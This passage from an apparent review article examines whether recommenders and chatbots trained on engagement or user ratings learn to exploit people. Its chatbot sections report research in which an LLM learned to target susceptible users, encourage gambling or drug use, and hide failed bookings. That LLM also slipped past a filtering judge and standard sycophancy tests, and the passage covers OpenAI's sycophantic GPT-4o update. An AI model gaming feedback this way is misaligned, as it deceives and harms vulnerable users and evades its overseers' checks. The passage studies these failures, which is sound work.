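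These studies compare personalisation with a bestseller list, so they show that learning from behaviour can help people, but not that purchases or clicks are the best target to learn from. Greminger (2022) addresses that question more directly by comparing rankings that maximise revenue with rankings that maximise consumer welfare. In the estimated model, consumers are only slightly worse off under the revenue-maximising rankings.

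Systems can ask people what they want instead of relying on their behavior, but people's answers are imperfect too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 users of a news service with what they clicked on. The category a user clicked on most was among their declared interests 77% of the time, only 15 percentage points above the 62% match when declared interests were randomly reassigned among users. People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for someone else partly to reduce this problem.

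Behaviour and stated wishes do not always conflict. *Compass* (2026) tests a feed that users steer by saying what they want more of and what they want to avoid. Compared with the other feed in the study, it contained more of the content users had asked for, and that content took up a larger share of their watch time. The larger share is partly expected because the feed contained more of that content, but users did watch what they had asked for.

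### Where each side is right

Defenders of engagement have a strong case when each choice requires thought and a later signal, such as a return, shows whether people regret it. Buying a sofa meets both conditions. An autoplaying video feed meets neither, and critics have the better case there, as they do for political posts that people react to but say they don't want. Choosing a film probably falls in between, since it takes some thought but viewers don't return films they regret choosing.

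A reward that adds up minutes also gives the heaviest users the most weight. For many of Allcott and colleagues' participants, time spent was a reasonable guide to what they wanted. But the 13% with more than 100 unwanted minutes a day accounted for over a quarter of all unwanted time, and an algorithm trained on total minutes learns disproportionately from them.

Asking people works best for detecting content they react to but don't want, as with the political tweets. It is less useful for predicting which of a thousand news stories someone will enjoy. Combining answers with behaviour may work better than using either alone, and a later section covers rewards that try to do this.

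Return visits, which Pinterest uses as a long-term goal, are a better measure than minutes because system 2 decides whether to open the app. But they are slow to fall when users become worse off. In the example with p = 0.9, the user has lost nine-tenths of the benefit and still comes back, since a visit is worth slightly more than staying away. People differ in what else they could be doing, so on a real service some would leave earlier, and a careful company could notice them leaving. But Allcott and colleagues found that past use raises later use, so some people may keep returning out of habit after the visits have stopped being worthwhile.

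## What do experiments on people show?

Most of the evidence that a system can gain by changing its users comes from simulations, whose designers decided beforehand how users would react. Experiments on people measure how they do react. But a system may infer someone's hidden state, exploit it or change it, and evidence that it can do one of these isn't evidence that it can do the others.

### Steering people in simple tasks

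The most direct demonstration is several years old. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used RL to push people toward choices that the researchers had picked in advance. An RL system needs far more practice than volunteers can give it, so they worked in three steps:

1. They collected data from people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. Like the network in YouTube's first system, it kept a running estimate of the person's hidden state.
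2. They froze this network and used it as a stand-in for people while they trained a second system, the adversary. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people, whom they recruited online.

In the first task, 157 people chose repeatedly between a square on the left and one on the right, and a happy or sad face told them whether they had won. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would win. It had to place exactly 25 wins on each square over the task, so always picking either one would win 25 times. People still picked the adversary's target square 70% of the time.

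To see how the adversary did this, Dezfouli and colleagues watched it play against the simulated person. It opened with a run of wins on the target square. Once the person had settled there, it used up the other square's wins in rounds when the person was unlikely to pick that square and so wouldn't see them. If the person switched squares, it briefly made the target square win more often. These tactics were specific to human habits. An adversary trained against Q-learning got Q-learning to pick the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to pick it only 58% of the time.

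The second task tested attention. In each of 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the person. It put more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people tend to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't come to expect them. The 139 people who got this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order. The adversary thus exploited waning attention without inferring any individual's state.

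The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could pass some to the adversary. The amount passed tripled, and the adversary decided what share to return. One version of the adversary was rewarded for keeping as much as possible. Playing against 209 people, it returned a lot in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It made significantly more money than a player that returned random shares. Like the app that shows a clip to a calm user, this adversary gave up early reward to create a state, in this case trust, that increased its reward later.

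Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible. It also repaid generously at first to build trust, but then shared the gains with the 155 people who played against it. The training method was the same, so the reward alone determined whether people gained or lost from their trust.

In the first task, the adversary had advantages that no feed has. It controlled every payoff, and people had no prior reason to prefer either square. The tasks were short, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether any effect lasted after the tasks ended. Their results show that RL trained on records of behaviour can find weaknesses in how people choose, and that weaknesses found in a model of their choices also exist in real people.

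The closest later work is a competition on the two-square task. Dan and Loewenstein launched it in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), before Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed the task and some of its data. Teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices, using either mathematical models of choice or psychological principles. Thousands of people each made 100 choices, according to *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor's account. *Towards Choice Engineering*, by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, reports that a model-based approach was the most successful. The model, CATIE, beat both Q-learning models and psychological strategies, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*. The competition confirms that a good model of choice helps to steer people in this task, but it did not repeat the test of an RL adversary.

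### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang analyse a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, whose recommender learns from people's responses. The platform has over 400 million daily users and shows the average user about 400 videos a day. In spring 2022 it ran a campaign against late-night use, for which 28 celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

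From 29 April to 6 May, the platform boosted the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost made a clip more likely to appear and ended for each user once one had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the remaining 90%. About 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder.

| Outcome during the campaign | Change for the whole group | Estimated change for users who got a reminder because of the boost |
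|---|---|---|
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +13.5% |
| Time on the app, 1–5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.9% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.8% |
| Time watching live streams | no significant change | no significant change |

The last column assumes that the whole effect came from the 16% of users who got a reminder only because of the boost.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% above the comparison group's for six weeks after the campaign, then became indistinguishable from it. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

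Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration, the process described earlier in which a campaign supplies data about a taste that the system had underestimated. In their model, the platform has an estimate m₀ of how much of the feed a user would like to fill with some type of content, while the user's true preference is θ. New responses move the estimate to

(1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the responses are more informative. Retraining and changing a feed is costly, so the platform changes it only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

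Suppose the platform estimates that a user wants one type of content to make up 2% of their feed, the true figure is 10%, and the threshold for changing the feed is 2 percentage points. The user rarely sees such content in ordinary use, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then rises only to 2.8%, and the feed doesn't change. If a campaign shows the user more of the content, ω might be 0.5. The estimate then rises to 6%, and the feed changes. The change lasts after the campaign ends because the platform now has a better estimate.

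#### Was it just novelty?

After the campaign, in which a celebrity told users to go to bed, the rest of their feed changed too. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, and for cars 1.8% smaller. In general, a category gained more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment. This suggests that the platform had revised its estimates of users' tastes. If people had merely enjoyed the reminder clips, the effect should have centred on those clips and faded with them.

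The clips might also have advertised celebrity content and anything similar, which should have made people more willing to watch those categories in particular. Luo and colleagues found that people played a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category, but the increase was unrelated to how closely the category was linked to celebrity videos. They attribute the increase to the platform also choosing better videos within each category. Greater attachment to the app overall could explain it too, although live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, showed no gain.

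The evidence for the proposed mechanism is still indirect, because Luo and colleagues observed changes in the feed, not the platform's estimates. Some results also fit the mechanism poorly. The share of celebrity entertainment, the category the platform is supposed to have learned about from the campaign, rose by only 0.58% after the campaign. This is about a hundredth of a percentage point, since the category made up about 2% of recommendations. The model also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated changes follow that pattern, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Late-night feeds may also differ from daytime ones, in which case staying up later would itself change a user's daily mix.

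A near-doubling of late-night use also seems a surprisingly large effect for one boosted clip of under 30 seconds. Watching the clip can't account for the extra time, so most of the increase must have come from what happened afterwards, in the feed or in the users.

#### Discovery or creation?

Luo and colleagues' model assumes, and so can't show, that a user's tastes (θ) never change and that the platform only discovers preferences that already exist. That is plausible, since a single short clip is unlikely to give anyone a new taste for games or anime. But eight weeks of a changed feed could also have altered what people liked, and a higher rate of playing recommended videos fits either explanation. Telling the two apart would require measuring tastes independently of the feed before and after the campaign.

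The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a live system inferred and exploited a hidden state, but not that it changed one. The system did not need to plan ahead to exploit the state. The platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as viewing time, likes and shares, and its staff did the exploration by boosting the clips.

Discovering a preference can still harm the user. Nobody measured whether the extra viewing was worth the lost sleep, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether users were better off. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing time alone can't show whether people valued the new videos more or just found them harder to stop watching.

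### Do recommendations change political attitudes?

Political attitudes are easier to measure than tastes in video because researchers can use standard survey questions. They are also what Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender changed. Field experiments on political attitudes have given mixed results, partly because "the algorithm" means something different in each one.

#### More partisan videos

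Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations. Half of them got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, and the other half got three. People could watch up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. The researchers surveyed them a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

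The more slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

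The difference in what people saw was small, though. Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos that agreed with the viewer's side by about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. With four choices each, that is about a quarter to half an extra video per person. In the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore removed the choice and showed people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became steadily more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level.

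Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence against the popular claim that YouTube radicalises people en masse, and the results do count against it for a single sitting. But the recommendations did not depend on a user's history, so the system inferred nothing about individuals and could not search for the videos that would change a particular person's views. The researchers also say they can't rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small, highly susceptible group.

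#### More or less hostility

Hostile posts make people angry, even if partisan videos persuade few of them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of the normal feed.

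Participants saw their usual feed for three days. For the next week, some had these posts pushed far down their feed, and others had about 11 extra ones inserted each day. The table gives each group's difference from its own control group. Participants rated their anger, sadness and warmth toward the other party on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
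| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

This is good evidence that a ranking can change people's states within days. The effects on warmth are uncertain because their confidence intervals come close to zero, but they point in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The change in mood did not last. After the experiment, there was no significant effect on how often participants reported having felt angry or sad.

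Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings toward the other party cool by roughly the same amount, two degrees of warmth, in three years. They measured the effect only once after the experiment, on the following day, so the study doesn't show how long it lasted.

A system gains from such a change in feelings only if the change also raises its reward. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in sessions, time spent, reposts or likes in either experiment. They detected an effect of posts on feelings, but not of feelings on engagement. A larger study might find a small effect on engagement, but these results don't suggest that an algorithm would get much extra engagement by making its users dislike the other party.

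A longer study supports the same conclusion. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a trial in which researchers changed the feeds of desktop users on three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings. The alternatives lowered an index of polarisation without lowering engagement.

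#### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues used a ranking they had designed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users in the United States to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. They paid the users to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

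About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. Effects are in standard deviations, relative to people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
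| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. Among those who switched it on, 25.2% thought the investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

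To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues collected posts from both feeds. The posts the algorithm picked averaged about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the other feed. The algorithm also showed a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts by political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations.

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts became 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched it on. Participants who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, which helps explain why switching it off did not reverse its effects. This may also explain why a large study with Meta during the 2020 election found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram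 with chronological ones.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from everyone else. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this properly.

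Still, this is the best evidence so far that a deployed feed algorithm changed what its users think. It is much weaker evidence that changing their opinions increased engagement. Engagement rose as opinions shifted, but the feed's more popular posts could have caused both. Someone who follows a new activist may well return more often to read that person's posts, which would increase the reward of an algorithm with a long horizon. The experiment didn't separate that effect from the appeal of the feed itself.

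### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment, including those from 2026, has shown that a deployed RL policy learned to change its users. Such an experiment would have to show both that people changed and that the system recommended different things because the change raised its later reward.

Outside researchers can compare X's feed with a chronological one, but they can't compare it with an otherwise identical myopic system, meaning one that ignores future rewards. Companies can run that comparison on their own systems. YouTube did this when it tested SlateQ against a myopic system, but the published result covers engagement and not changes in users' tastes or opinions.

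Companies can also run experiments at the necessary scale. Zielnicki and colleagues describe a five-week Netflix experiment designed to measure how recommendations affect viewing choices. Netflix showed some types of title more often and others less often, with eight groups of about a million users each. A trial of the same size could include a survey of users' tastes some months later.

Even a well-designed trial can miss slow changes. If an algorithm moved opinions by 0.005 standard deviations a week, the difference after seven weeks would be 0.035 standard deviations. With 2,500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in averages is about 0.028, so the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a significant effect. If the change continued at the same rate for two years, it would reach 0.52 standard deviations, more than four times the largest effect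 on attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues found.

A small susceptible group is just as easy to miss. If 2% of users change by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change, the average moves by 0.02 standard deviations, and the same trial would detect that shift about one time in nine. Researchers can look for such a group directly only if they know which characteristic makes people susceptible. Liu and colleagues checked age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found no differences.

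These trials could also miss changes that happen soon after people join a platform. Most participants had used the platform for years, so any such changes had already happened in both groups. Gauthier and colleagues got around this problem only because X let some users avoid the algorithm, and most platforms have no comparable group.

The comparison group may also be affected. On the short-video platform, one recommender learned from all users, so what it learned from those who saw reminders could have changed other people's feeds. Luo and colleagues conclude that their estimates are, if anything, too low. If an algorithm slowly changed the whole population, both groups would change together, and the difference between them could stay at zero.

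These reasons explain how a trial could miss an effect, but they aren't evidence that the effect exists. We also can't estimate a long-term effect by multiplying a weekly effect by the number of weeks, because people get used to things and also hear from friends, newspapers and rival apps. The anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not last after the experiment ended, and in the sleep-reminder experiment the increase in late-night use shrank from about 14% to under 4% in eight weeks.

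## Do chatbots trained on user feedback learn to manipulate?

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings resembles a bandit choosing headlines. The context is the conversation so far, the arm is the chatbot's reply, and the reward is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training makes well-rated kinds of reply more likely. But the chatbot writes its replies instead of picking them from a list, so it can fit each one to a particular person. People also describe their worries, habits and opinions in what they type, so a chatbot can often learn about their moods or weaknesses directly, while a feed has to infer them from clicks.

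Companies have mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but they have good reason to use ratings from users too, since these are free and show what customers like. Annotators and users can both reward bad answers. But a chatbot normally knows nothing about the annotator, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. A user who rates a reply has often described their own problem in the conversation, so the chatbot can learn to fit its replies to what users reveal about themselves.

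### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where such training can lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and repeated these steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
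2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that makes ten of each.
4. A training method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, makes the first group's replies more likely and the second group's less likely. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

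They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations came from four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Confirm the booking anyway, ignore the error, or cast doubt on the plan |
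| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot rarely behaved harmfully, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the training method tries new behaviour only through random variation in the replies, and the best-rated replies often contradicted the model's safety training. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

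None of this required much planning. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot gave one reply and received one rating, much like a contextual bandit. In the advice setting, it gave two replies and could raise its later rating by influencing what the user did between them. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with the shorter conversations.

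They call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" better describes deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit a user's state, and weaker evidence that it can learn to change it.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, whereas many real people would rate honest advice higher. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

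Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Given two conversations that differed only in the notes about the user's character, the trained model supported the harmful habit in one but not the other.

This chatbot got its highest total rating by treating the two groups of users differently, whereas the app that couldn't distinguish calm users from hooked ones had to compromise between them.

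The way the experiment selected examples may also have helped. The thumbs-up group contained only the top 6.25% of conversations. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply nearly a third of the examples the chatbot learned to imitate.

The notes came close to telling the chatbot whom it could exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with half of the users gameable:

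- In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" prompts a safety-trained model to take more care.
- In another, there were no notes and only faint hints in the user's message. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart when it had one reply, but not when it had two.
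- In a third, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to find out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

With equal numbers in each group, the last result means that about one in five harmful conversations involved someone who didn't reward harm. A chatbot that targets users who seem susceptible will also harm some who aren't.

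### Why safety training, filters and tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale, and tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed much of this, although its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions described hiding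 an error as deception.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became clearly harmful. It learned from borderline conversations that the judge let through, and its behavior became more harmful than what those conversations contained.

Standard tests detected little of the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether its comments on a poem, argument or maths solution become kinder when the user claims to like the work. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot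 scored the same as the original.

These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, such as a dependent person asking for permission to gamble. Adding safety data made the results more misleading, because it improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

When Williams and colleagues asked the chatbot to explain its motives before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it encouraged drug use. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

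### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

The experiments share a weakness with the simulated recommenders. Williams and colleagues decided that some users would reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how many real people do. The settings are also artificial in other ways, since the booking tool always fails and, in the advice setting, the harmful choice leads to a good experience and better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. They didn't experiment on real users because repeated releases would have been very costly and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

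Their main defence is that only a small minority has to behave like the gameable users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Platformer that "a very small percentage" of users have parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional attachments) with its models. In the therapy experiment, a very small percentage of gameable users was enough, although people attached to a chatbot don't necessarily reward harmful advice.

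This defence answers only part of the objection. Some people probably would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that approved of their gambling. But the simulated users rated every reply and followed consistent rules, whereas real users rate few replies and for many different reasons, so a pattern among 2% of them would be much harder to learn. However, a large service has far more conversations to learn from, and the favourite-colour experiment shows that any trait that correlates with susceptibility can serve as a cue.

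Except where safety data was added, the experiments also used user ratings as the only reward. Commercial chatbots are trained on several rewards at once, and the other rewards may limit harmful behavior, depending on how heavily each is weighted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

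OpenAI published two accounts of the causes. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training. It attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second account, published on 2 May, is more specific. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

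The checks before release failed in a similar way to those in the simulation. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage, so the trial relied partly on the same signal as the new reward. Replies that pleased people for bad reasons could do well in both. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

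This is good evidence that optimising for ratings can make a real chatbot worse in ways that its developer's tests miss. It is weaker evidence about manipulation aimed at vulnerable people, because neither account examines whether the model treated them differently. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

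### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on user feedback.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 over competition from Google. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he wanted "better use of user signals". The *Sprint* article also reports that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day, and staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed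 little improvement in science or reasoning, so users probably preferred them for their manner.

When OpenAI prepared to withdraw GPT-4o, a small group of users who liked its manner begged Altman to keep it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had taken feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm the newer models are. Warmth is different from sycophancy, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which of them the user liked.

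Newer models appear to be safer. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, published in October 2026, cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 is more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

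By then, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The article also mentions reports linking long chatbot conversations to suicides and killings, but these reports don't establish that the conversations caused the deaths.

Other companies' models can be sycophantic too. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't show whether user ratings, annotators' ratings or something else caused the sycophancy.

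### Meta's engagement-trained characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for engagement. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase both "breadth", which is how regularly people engage with the characters, and "depth", which is how much they engage if they engage at all. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. Seven increased both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

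The team couldn't train directly on a week's engagement, so it built models that score individual replies. The main one learned from annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging. Others learned from real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct reward for RL. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the reward reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. They also often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions. Meta still uses the predictions in a weaker way, to help decide which of the model's several replies to a message goes into its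 training data.

Version 12 was optimised too hard for an imperfect score. In 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, the scoring model rated Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's. No successful version had reached that rate, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the rate below 65%.

That limit helps when the score stops predicting engagement, but it doesn't help when engagement is no longer a good measure of users' welfare. Nie and colleagues report engagement, style, refusals and how well the model follows instructions, but not whether users were better off. Over the 15 versions, preachy replies fell by about 31% and replies with a positive tone rose by about 33%. This may mean that users found the characters more pleasant, or that the characters became less likely to tell users something unwelcome.

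Meta's RL optimises one reply at a time, so it doesn't plan a conversation. But the company judges each version by a week of use, and choosing versions this way can favour those that change users, even if each was trained only to optimise single replies. Nie and colleagues didn't check whether any version increased use by making people more dependent on its characters.

### Are chatbots repeating the history of feeds?

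Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that chatbot developers are relying on short-term signals, much as recommender designers did. Early recommenders optimised for clicks, views and likes. When these turned out to be poor guides to users' longer-term interests, companies moved to "long-term value", but usually measured it by retention or continued engagement.

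Denton and colleagues at Google see the same weakness in training chatbots on ratings of single replies. A reply that does a student's homework may get an excellent rating while the student learns less. A chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel may feel supportive but make the user less willing to repair the relationship. They group the possible long-term harms into thinking skills, relationships, emotional health, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives.

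The evidence for these harms is uneven. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined as they used AI, but some of the societal effects they discuss are still speculative. They also cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness or helped people practise difficult conversations. They don't claim that training on short-term ratings is the only cause of the harms, and they acknowledge that researchers struggle to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour.

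The strongest parallel between chatbots and feeds is that both can be trained on a misleading measure. OpenAI and Meta both found that immediate ratings can reward flattery, just as clicks can reward sensational headlines. But optimizing over a longer horizon helps only if the later measure reflects users' welfare, because it can also reward a chatbot for making its users dependent.

Measuring welfare directly raises the problem of who defines it. People disagree about what a good life involves, and a company may be paternalistic if it tries to benefit users by overriding what they want. Denton and colleagues therefore want developers to state whose welfare a system serves, over what period and by which values. They don't propose replacing users' immediate preferences with a single definition of well-being.

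## Which changes to the reward or the training reduce the incentive?

Making a system myopic doesn't guarantee that it won't change its users, and context swapping had little effect on the simulated news site. Other remedies change the reward for each choice. Some subtract reward when users change, some exclude the reward that comes from changing them, and some replace clicks with a better measure of what people want. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations.

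### Penalising changes in taste

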